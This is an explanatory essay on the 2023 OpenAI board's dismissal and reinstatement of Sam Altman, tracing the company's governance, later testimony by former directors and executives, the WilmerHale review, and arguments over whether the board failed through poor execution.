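# Strategic lessons the AI safety community drew from the OpenAI board crisis

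## The board crisis and the strategy it tested

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Wednesday 22 November he had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were on their way out. The crisis drew particular attention from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, advocates and forum writers whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. That community holds no single view, but many of its members had spent years trying to influence AI companies from within, and they seemed to have got furthest on OpenAI's board. The directors used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not make the decision hold. People in the community have argued ever since about why the dismissal failed and what they should do differently.

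### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected to raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a profit-making subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a short statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a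 minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

The arrangement was legally solid. Nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced the chain of control in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit owned a company that acted as general partner of one profit-making entity and as manager of another, in which Microsoft held a minority share. The second entity's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that the company might never make a profit. The directors owed their fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, not to shareholders. Press reports at the time valued the profit-making side at $80 billion to $90 billion, and Microsoft had put some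 $13 billion into OpenAI. Yet neither Microsoft nor any other major investor had power at board level, which would be very odd at an ordinary private company of that size, as MacLellan (2023) pointed out during the crisis in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at the company. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman.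 Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them. On a board of nine, those four votes would have been one short of a majority.

### Five days in November

The board announced its decision on the Friday, at about midday in California. OpenAI (2023) said that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman was to give up the chair but keep his post at the company. Brockman, who had not taken part in the decision, resigned within hours. Microsoft had received almost no warning. A message to employees over the weekend ruled out several explanations, including malfeasance and anything to do with the company's safety practices, and described a breakdown in communications between Altman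 and the board. The directors did not explain their decision at length until much later.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and on Sunday he went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate it, but the talks failed. Murati had by then come to want him back, and the board replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. By Monday, Altman and Brockman had joined Microsoft to lead a new AI team, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) reports that Microsoft also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who followed them. Employees who quit on Monday could therefore expect the same salary, and many of the same colleagues, at a far richer company.

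On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 signatures by the end of the day, 97 per cent of the roughly 770 employees. Their motives are disputed. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever's was close behind. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman three days earlier, and he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

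After he changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held a legal majority, as three of the four remaining directors listed in Friday's statement. They could have kept refusing, but they faced the prospect of governing a company with hardly any employees.

They settled late on Tuesday. Early on Wednesday, Eastern time, Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported that Altman would return and that two new directors would join: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Taylor sent staff the formal terms at the end of the month. Taylor became chair. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost theirs. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not rejoin the board at that point, and the new board promised an independent review of what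 had happened. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee, and he thanked Microsoft for having been "ready to welcome all of us" had the negotiations failed.

The outcome was a compromise only on the board's membership. Altman did not get a board of his own choosing, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on it. But he returned to run OpenAI, which completely reversed the board's decision to remove him.

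### The inside strategy

The inside strategy is the attempt to make AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced systems, safer by funding them, sitting on their boards or working for them. The reasoning is that if a few companies are going to build a dangerous technology whatever anyone else does, their internal decisions matter a great deal, and a person present for those decisions can do more than an outside critic. The outside strategy is to put pressure on the labs through law, courts, the press or public opinion. The same person or funder can pursue both, though each can interfere with the other. For example, a director who publicly criticises her own company may lose her board seat.

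Money was the earliest route into the labs. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and under its terms Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and only a little from what the money would pay for. Staff were another route. Researchers who worried about AI risk took jobs at the labs to work on safety or to be present for important decisions, and by 2023 Sutskever was one of the leaders of an OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people.

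These routes give people different powers. A donor can attach conditions to a grant, but the conditions lapse when the money runs out or the recipient finds richer backers, and OpenAI found much richer ones. An employee can do safety work and argue for it in meetings, but she answers to a manager, who answers to the chief executive. Only a director can vote on whether the chief executive keeps his job. If the inside strategy could stop a lab whose leader resisted, it would most likely do so through a board seat.

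### Why the crisis looked like a test

Altman had himself pointed to the board as the safeguard. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in the summer of 2023, as Fortune (2023) recalled during the crisis. He was then warning governments about the dangers of the technology he was building, and he was addressing the question of why anyone should trust him with it. His remark amounted to a fairly precise prediction that the directors could remove him if they concluded that he should not lead the company, a conclusion they reached that November.

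Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, told Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023), published on the day of the settlement, drew a similar lesson. It argued that OpenAI had built its structure so that a nonprofit board could remove a chief executive who put shareholder value ahead of humanity, but that pressure from investors prevailed even though the board was full of serious believers in AI risk.

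Altman described the same events in nearly opposite terms. At Davos two months later, he said that the board "did have all of the power", and that he had not thought of coming back until some of the directors telephoned him the next morning. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because a board may have the legal right to decide (formal authority) without being able to make its decision hold when staff, investors and partners resist it (effective control). Altman's remark is true of the board's formal authority, while Ord's is about its effective control.

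The crisis was an imperfect test of the strategy. The directors gave lack of candour as their ground, and the message to employees expressly denied that safety practices had anything to do with the dismissal, so the crisis cannot show what would have happened had a board tried to halt a particular dangerous model and said so. It was also a single case, in which a small board with vacant seats faced an unusually popular chief executive whose largest partner was ready to hire the entire company. Semafor's account of the directors fits Toner and Sutskever well, but it fits D'Angelo, a technology executive, less clearly. The crisis is direct evidence only about board seats, not about whether grants or safety jobs do any good, though many people afterwards wrote as though all three had failed together. Still, no earlier case had come close as a test, because here a board with a legal duty to humanity,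 with members who took that duty seriously, had tried to overrule the head of a leading AI lab.

### Execution error and premise error

Suppose a woman plans to take the nine o'clock train to work but doesn't get there. If she overslept and reached the station at ten past, she made an execution error. Her plan was sound but she carried it out badly, and an alarm clock would fix the problem. If the nine o'clock doesn't run on Mondays, she made a premise error, because her plan rested on a false assumption and would have failed even if she had been on time. She can also make both errors at once by arriving late for a train that doesn't run that day, in which case her lateness doesn't explain why she didn't get to work.

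Both diagnoses of OpenAI were circulating before the crisis ended. On the Monday, MacLellan put the question to governance experts. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, said the board might have made the right call but undermined its own goals by carrying it out poorly. That would be an execution error. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown's business school thought the nonprofit structure was sensible in itself, but wondered whether the pressure to make money from the technology was "just too great". If it was, the failure was a premise error, because a more carefully drafted press statement would not have removed that pressure.

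Much practical advice depends on which diagnosis is right. If the directors failed in execution, safety advocates should keep seeking board seats and prepare far better to use them. If the premise was false, a seat on such a board gives much less power than it appears to, and the money and careers that went into winning such seats might do more good in regulation or litigation. The sequence of events alone fits either diagnosis. Observers saw a badly explained dismissal collapse, and they have to infer from other evidence what would have happened to a well-explained one.

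Some of that evidence is testimony. What did the directors believe they were doing, and do the accounts that they and others have since given under their own names, some of them under oath, support them? Some of it is about power. Could any board have prevailed against employees who held valuable shares and had a standing offer from Microsoft? Other labs have since designed their own boards and trusts, and OpenAI has redesigned its board. Would the new arrangements hold where the old one failed? Does a director or a safety researcher at a lab lose the freedom to criticise it, and does the work they do there make up for the loss? Employees were the decisive force in November 2023. Could they ever act as a check on a lab instead of protecting its chief executive, and what protection would the law give those who tried? If self-governance is not enough, how much can legislators, attorneys general,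 judges and campaigners do in its place? The inside strategy did not end with the crisis. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Paul Christiano among the nonprofit's directors. He is a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant in 2017.

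## What the people who removed Altman said later

The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and examples of it came out piecemeal over the next three years. Toner has spoken most often. She had given a press interview by 7 December 2023 (Robison, 2023). Her first long interview after OpenAI closed its own investigation was on the podcast *The TED AI Show* on 28 May 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

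Most of the other accounts date from the spring of 2026. In April The New Yorker published a roughly 18,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In May Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Murati and Altman gave sworn testimony before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins. Lying under oath carries legal risk, which gives this testimony an advantage over a podcast. But lawyers chose the questions, and Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest. The verdict also could not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

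### What the board did not know

Toner's main complaint is that Altman kept the directors from getting the information they needed to oversee the company. She said, according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that for years he had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Several of her examples support only the charge of withholding information, which is less serious than lying.

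Her best-known example is ChatGPT. Toner said that the directors had no advance notice of its release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She repeated this in a video deposition shown to jurors. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the crisis, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release going ahead without any communication with it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. The Verge's reporters also noticed that her answers in court often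 differed slightly from those in her deposition, but her account of the ChatGPT release agreed with what Toner had said in public two years earlier.

Two former directors have sworn that Altman did not tell the board. His motive is harder to establish, and Toner has explained the episode in two ways. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that it showed how quickly AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. In her deposition, she said it had led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated" to help the board with its oversight. Both explanations may be right, but haste is a much weaker reason to dismiss a chief executive than a lasting reluctance to accept oversight.

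Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The board could not enforce its limits on directors' financial stakes without knowing what they owned. But a person can be a fund's legal owner without profiting from it. Toner did not say what Altman stood to gain, and she gave no evidence in the interview beyond her own account.

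*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker report of a stranger omission. When Altman became chief executive, he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both thought it necessary. The board found out later and was alarmed, since Altman had in effect given two colleagues a power that belonged to the directors. This is one of the better-attested incidents, because all three men confirmed the pact to the magazine, though they disagree with it about what the pact meant. The article, by Farrow and Marantz, described a secret bargain in which Altman got the top job in return for the promise. Altman said he took the job only because others asked him to, and Brockman said that the arrangement was informal and that Altman had volunteered it over their objections.

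For people worried about AI risk, the most important of Toner's examples concerns safety. She said that on multiple occasions Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so that the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what to change. She gave no details on the podcast. Farrow and Marantz reported a related case. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, also remembered the breach and told the magazine that it got almost no response. Again the charge is that Altman left something out, in this case something that a board responsible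 for safety would plainly have wanted to know.

McCauley also testified at the trial. The Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports that she spoke about the decision to dismiss Altman, but does not quote her. The India episode is more useful because it concerns a particular event that another person remembers.

### The paper of October 2023

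In the autumn of 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper for policymakers, which led to her most widely reported quarrel with Altman. Bilawal Sidhu, who interviewed her for *The TED AI Show*, said Altman was unhappy because the paper seemed critical of OpenAI and more favourable to Anthropic, a competitor. It also came out while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its products.

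Altman's displeasure is understandable, since a company under investigation does not want one of its directors to publish criticism that the investigators can read. Toner could reply that her duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not the company's reputation, and that publishing research for policymakers was part of her job at Georgetown. Reasonable people could disagree about whether she should have warned her colleagues or left OpenAI out of the paper.

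Toner says that none of this played any part in the dismissal. She alleges that after the paper came out, Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board. Transformer notes that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had already reported much the same thing. If true, this is worse than the silence about ChatGPT, because a busy chief executive can forget to mention a product launch but is much less likely to make a false statement to one director about another out of haste. On the podcast, however, Toner did not say what the lies were or which directors heard them.

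Toner placed the attempt to remove her in late October, when she and other directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman. If her dates are right, the quarrel cannot have started the move against him, though it probably hardened it. It also gave her a personal stake, because she was the target of Altman's alleged lies and a few weeks later cast one of the four votes to remove him. Other people were complaining to the board about Altman that same month, for reasons unrelated to her paper. Their complaints are the main evidence against the uncharitable reading that Toner and Altman were each trying to remove the other and she succeeded first. Altman has since denied in general terms that he tried to deceive the board. What he told the other directors about Toner, and whether he believed it, is still disputed.

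### Complaints from senior staff

The most damaging complaints came from Altman's senior colleagues. In October 2023, Toner said, two executives began telling the board about experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They described a toxic atmosphere and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They said Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and that giving him feedback was pointless because he would not change. They also sent screenshots and other documents showing some of the incidents. Toner and McCauley repeated the substance of this in The Economist the same week as the podcast. Toner did not name the two executives, but she complained that they had since tried to minimise what they had told the board. Transformer took her to mean Murati, who had publicly played down her part in the board's decision.

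Sutskever had compiled a much larger file on Altman. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his worries about Altman. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* summarises The New Yorker's findings on the memos he prepared for the board, which drew on some seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents. One memo opened with a list whose first item was "Lying". Sutskever alleged that Altman had promised one job to two different people and had contradicted himself about who would take part in a livestream. He also accused Altman of lying about safety protocols. He concluded that such conduct did not make for an environment in which anyone could create a safe AGI. According to thezvi, the memos were aimed at Brockman as well as Altman, and Sutskever sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

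Some of these allegations are much more serious than others. A muddle over a livestream is trivial, and a careless manager might promise one job to two people without meaning to deceive either. A lie about safety protocols would be serious even on its own.

On 11 May 2026 Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, in ways that hurt trust and productivity. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) says he testified that he spent about a year gathering the evidence. A CNN report carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) says "months", while the local station's own report says he testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. The year may therefore be how long he had doubts, rather than how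 long he spent collecting evidence. Sutskever called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw.

Sutskever's testimony deserves some weight because it did not obviously serve his interests. He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal if the trial damaged the company, and he had already said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The memos call for more caution because Sutskever was building a case against Altman rather than reviewing his conduct even-handedly. Anyone who spends months looking for contradictions in what a chief executive tells his staff will find some.

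Murati's testimony is a useful check because she wanted Altman to stay. In a recording that the jury watched on 6 May, she said that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said that he created chaos, was at times deceptive with her and others, set executives against each other and undermined her as chief technology officer. Robertson and colleagues report her saying that after his return he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Yet in November 2023 she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and she told the court that they had not followed a process that anyone could trust. Murati has since co-founded an AI company, so she is not disinterested either, but that can hardly explain why she defended Altman's position as chief executive while criticising his behaviour.

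Sutskever and Murati both said under oath, from their own experience of working under Altman, that he told people inconsistent things and turned executives against one another. Toner's evidence adds less on this point than it may seem to, because much of what she knew about Altman's treatment of his executives came from the executives. Sutskever thought the conduct disqualified Altman from running the company, but Murati did not. More evidence about livestreams or job offers would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much dishonesty a board should tolerate in a very effective chief executive.

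Other complaints about Altman are older. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's head of research before he left to found Anthropic, wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". According to The New Yorker, Amodei once confronted Altman about a clause in an agreement with Microsoft, Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this. Toner cited press reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator had fired Altman and that managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to do so. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disputes The New Yorker's version of how Altman left. If the stories are accurate, other people found Altman hard to trust before OpenAI's directors did, but the stories are poor evidence of what he told those directors in 2022 and 2023.

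### Altman's answer

Altman gave evidence on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. He said there had been "misunderstandings" with the directors who dismissed him, and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He said he had not known of some of the accusations the lawyer put to him. He also criticised how the board had handled his removal, calling it an "incredible betrayal".

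The lawyers also pressed him on his investments. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists OpenAI's dealings with several companies in which he held a stake, including Helion, a fusion energy company whose board he had chaired until recently. Zilis had testified that, while she was a director, she worried about a possible deal with Helion because Altman and Brockman were both investors and Helion had no product yet. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, which a board has good reason to watch closely. It does not show that Altman hid anything, and Zilis evidently knew about the investments.

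Altman had a strong motive to present himself well, since Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job, but the evidence does not rule out his explanation. Toner conceded that he could come up with an innocent-sounding account of any single incident, and she told the court that the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", with no one cause. Their case rested on the incidents taken together. Such a case is strongest when the errors all point the same way, and here they largely do. Ordinary misunderstandings would sometimes leave a board with too much information or needlessly alarmed, but in the incidents that Toner, McCauley and the magazine described, the board always ended up knowing too little. However, these are also the incidents that Altman's critics remembered and chose to tell, and they had no reason to keep track of the times he briefed them properly.

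The New Yorker also described a tense call soon after the dismissal, in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall saying this. Even if he did, he had just been fired and could have said it as easily in exasperation as in confession. His intent therefore remains uncertain, even where the omission itself is well attested.

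### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal, according to an update from Taylor. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including some with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of the findings. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

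Parts of the summary support the old board. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems in the company's management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But WilmerHale also found that the directors had moved on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. Toner does not really dispute the lack of warning. She said that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they were sure that Altman would do everything in his power to stop them if he found out.

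WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is much weaker than an acquittal, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. The dismissal could still have been entirely reasonable. The summary contains no finding on the most important question, whether Altman had in fact misled the directors. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had stated their reasons accurately, but that does not mean they were right about Altman. The summary's list of things that did not prompt the decision includes OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not Altman's statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

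Taylor repeated the same list when he responded to Toner's podcast interview. He said he was disappointed that she continued to revisit the subject, and he pointed out that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. He did not address her statements about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the safety processes.

OpenAI never published a full report on its inquiry. Toner and McCauley objected to this in their Economist article, and Zilis told the jury that her greatest concern about the affair was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Six people involved told The New Yorker that the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency, and the magazine's reporters learned that directors had received the findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received one. A person with direct knowledge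 called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the inquiry might require another investigation.

OpenAI released nothing that would let an outsider check the lawyers' reasoning. Employees may speak more freely about their chief executive if they know he won't see their words in print, which is a good reason to keep such a report private, but a company can also remove names. The summary is most persuasive where it goes against the interests of the people who released it, such as in its finding that the old directors did not misdescribe their reasons. Its support for the new board's confidence in Altman is the least persuasive part, because it does not address the accusation on which that confidence should depend.

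### Safety or trust

The old directors and the company that forced them out agree that the dismissal was not a dispute over safety. WilmerHale found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Taylor described it to reporters as "simply a breakdown in trust". In February 2025 Toner, the director who has said most about the crisis, told Greenberg (2025), in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, that within hours of the dismissal people had settled on a story about safety versus progress and a frightened board, and that this story was "not at all connected to reality". Many people still think of the crisis as a fight over a dangerous technology. Toner's sworn account also focuses on Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

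Safety was nevertheless part of the quarrel. Toner counted inaccurate reports about safety processes among her reasons for distrusting Altman. The two executives specifically doubted that he should lead the company to AGI. Sutskever discussed the prospects for safe AGI in his memos and later said in court that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI. Toner told SRF that the board's job was to make sure that the company did the right thing, and that it could not do this without trusting the chief executive. A hospital board might similarly dismiss a manager for concealing infection rates, even if it knew of no patient who had died, because that breach of trust could endanger patients.

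This account fits the evidence better than either simple story. It is consistent with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors need not have feared any particular product, and it explains why they saw misleading information as a threat to the mission and not just as discourtesy. It also fits what Toner said in November 2026 on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she said she would "of course" vote the same way again, although the directors had known that it would be painful. Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said that the world was in trouble if its hopes rested on one person's trustworthiness, and she argued for different structures that would involve more people.

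The lessons people draw from the crisis depend heavily on why they think the directors removed Altman. If the directors acted over safety, the crisis shows what happens to a board that puts caution ahead of growth, which is bad news for any lab that promises to restrain itself. If they acted because Altman had not been honest with them, the same thing could have happened at a bank or a charity, and the first remedy to consider would be a source of information that the chief executive does not control. The testimony favours the second explanation, though the directors' distrust extended to what Altman told them about safety.

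## The case that the board failed in execution

Many people who think the directors were right about Altman also think they threw away a case they could have won. Their argument has four premises:

1. The directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.
2. They had the legal authority to do it.
3. Their own mistakes turned OpenAI's staff, its senior executives and Microsoft against the dismissal.
4. Without those mistakes, the dismissal would have held.

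If all four are true, the board made an execution error, and safety advocates who win board seats mainly need to learn how to dismiss a chief executive competently. The first premise rests on the directors' conclusion that they could not believe what Altman told them. Few people dispute the second. In a January 2024 critique of the board, the American law firm Foley & Lardner accepted that the directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but doubted that they could entirely disregard investors and employees in the name of humanity.

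The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. Even if the directors made every mistake their critics list, they may have been bound to lose anyway. So for each mistake, the critics need to show that the directors had a better choice and that it would have changed what somebody important did.

### A dismissal without evidence

Forum writers in the AI safety community criticised the directors within days for giving no example of Altman's lack of candour. One wrote that almost all the outrage was about how the board had fired Altman, and that people would have reacted very differently if the directors had consulted the right people and had a proper report ready. Another called the silence an own goal. This writer conceded that boards often part quietly with chief executives, but said this is usually because both sides have agreed to save face, and Altman had made no such agreement. The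 same writer had spoken to a couple of OpenAI employees and believed they were sincerely frustrated at being told so little.

One weakness of the claim about the report is that its author imagined the directors explaining why they thought OpenAI was acting recklessly. The directors had denied that safety practices were behind the dismissal, so they could not honestly have published that explanation. They could have published a report about the chief executive's lack of candour, but employees would probably have found it less alarming, because a chief executive who keeps his board badly informed can still seem like an excellent boss to his employees.

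Even so, the directors could have said much more. Several of the examples Toner gave in 2024, including ChatGPT's release and the Startup Fund, came from the directors' own experience. The directors could have published these on a single page on the Friday they fired Altman.

The directors' best defence is the confidentiality of their sources. The evidence about how Altman treated his executives came from people who were afraid of him, and Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that outsiders did not appreciate how frightened people were of going against him. Publishing the executives' screenshots could have exposed them to retaliation and discouraged everyone else at the company from confiding in a director. That is a good reason to withhold the screenshots, but not the incidents the directors had witnessed themselves. Describing those incidents would have been better than presenting no case, even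 though the case would have been weaker and one incident, Altman's alleged attempt to push Toner off the board by lying about her, might have made the whole dismissal look like a personal quarrel.

The directors could also have asked the executives who complained to sign a statement, and they had several weeks to do so. If an executive had refused, the directors would have learned that she probably wouldn't defend the decision to her own staff either.

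### Whom the directors kept in the dark

Lawyers at Foley & Lardner complained that Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did, that the directors had excluded Brockman, the board's chair, from their deliberations, and that they seemed to have ignored a pending sale of employees' shares. A text message among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, fits the first complaint. At 11:44 on the Friday morning, shortly before the announcement, Murati wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that she had something "extremely urgent and important" and asked for a five-minute call. Microsoft's leaders may therefore have heard the news from Murati, the new interim chief executive, rather than from the directors.

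A director could have called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the Thursday evening, explained the decision and asked him to back Murati. The directors' defence is that Altman might have found out. This is plausible, because Altman had worked closely with Nadella and one call between them would have ended the secrecy. But if the directors had called Nadella an hour before the announcement, Altman would have had almost no time to organise resistance, though they would also have had little time to persuade Nadella.

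An earlier call might not have achieved much. On Friday afternoon Nadella wrote on Twitter that Microsoft was committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team" (Fortune, 2023). His first public position was therefore compatible with Altman's removal. By Sunday morning, according to Altman's account to Murati, Nadella had joined Altman in rejecting D'Angelo's request for more time. The short notice on Friday cannot by itself explain why Nadella's position changed over the weekend.

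The same fear of a leak kept the directors from preparing OpenAI's senior staff. The fear was more reasonable here, since any of a dozen executives might have told Altman out of loyalty or shock. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the directors had so little ready for when the news came out. The four directors had been discussing the dismissal for weeks, and in that time they and their lawyers could have drafted an explanation for employees, decided who would call whom in the first hour, and worked out what to do if staff threatened to leave.

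Foley & Lardner's lawyers thought a board in this position should plan several moves ahead and bring in bankers, public relations specialists and other outside advisers. They suspected that any consultation had been cursory. Toner later disclosed that the board's lawyers had known about the planned dismissal, but lawyers can do only part of this preparation. The most likely reason the board lacked a plan for the aftermath is that, as WilmerHale found, the directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

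*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published in the business school INSEAD's INSEAD Knowledge, partly blames the board's composition. The directors had limited experience, had lost three colleagues whom they seemed unable to replace, and lacked people with the corporate standing to manage the relationship with Microsoft. The article is less harsh on the directors than most critics are, arguing that OpenAI's founders had probably "set up" the board to fail, partly because the three founders on it were drifting apart. It says good directors should make divided founders reconcile or leave instead of taking sides. That advice suits a quarrel over strategy better than a charge of dishonesty, where a director may have to decide which founder is telling the truth. Still, a better-run board can fix inexperience and empty seats, so they count as execution errors.

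### Other people's explanations

The directors' silence after Friday probably hurt them more than the brevity of their first statement. On Sunday morning Scott emailed Nadella and other Microsoft executives his best understanding of what had happened, writing that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over a variety of issues (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). This was partly true, but Scott was describing a decision by four directors about honesty as one man's feud with his manager. Two days after the dismissal, senior people at OpenAI's most important partner were still trying to work out the reasons for themselves.

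Altman, meanwhile, flew home to San Francisco on the day of his dismissal and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi. He told the magazine that he urged his supporters to relax and stopped work each evening for cocktails, but that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

The directors issued another statement on the Sunday, standing by their decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This was clearer than Friday's announcement, but it still gave no example. The employees' letter reported a much more quotable remark, saying the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That was a disastrous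 thing to tell people who were afraid for their jobs, though it is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purposes, since a charity that exists to benefit humanity need not always preserve its subsidiary.

Some forum writers guessed that the directors were following legal advice to say as little as possible, which would have been ordinary advice because a public accusation of dishonesty invites a lawsuit. Toner's account does not establish what the board's lawyers recommended. If they did recommend silence, the directors accepted advice that protected them in court but lost them the staff's support. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner said soon after the crisis that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her, which she called an "intimidation" tactic. That may help explain why inexperienced directors became so guarded, but they could have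 protected their sources and still given the staff an example of the alleged dishonesty.

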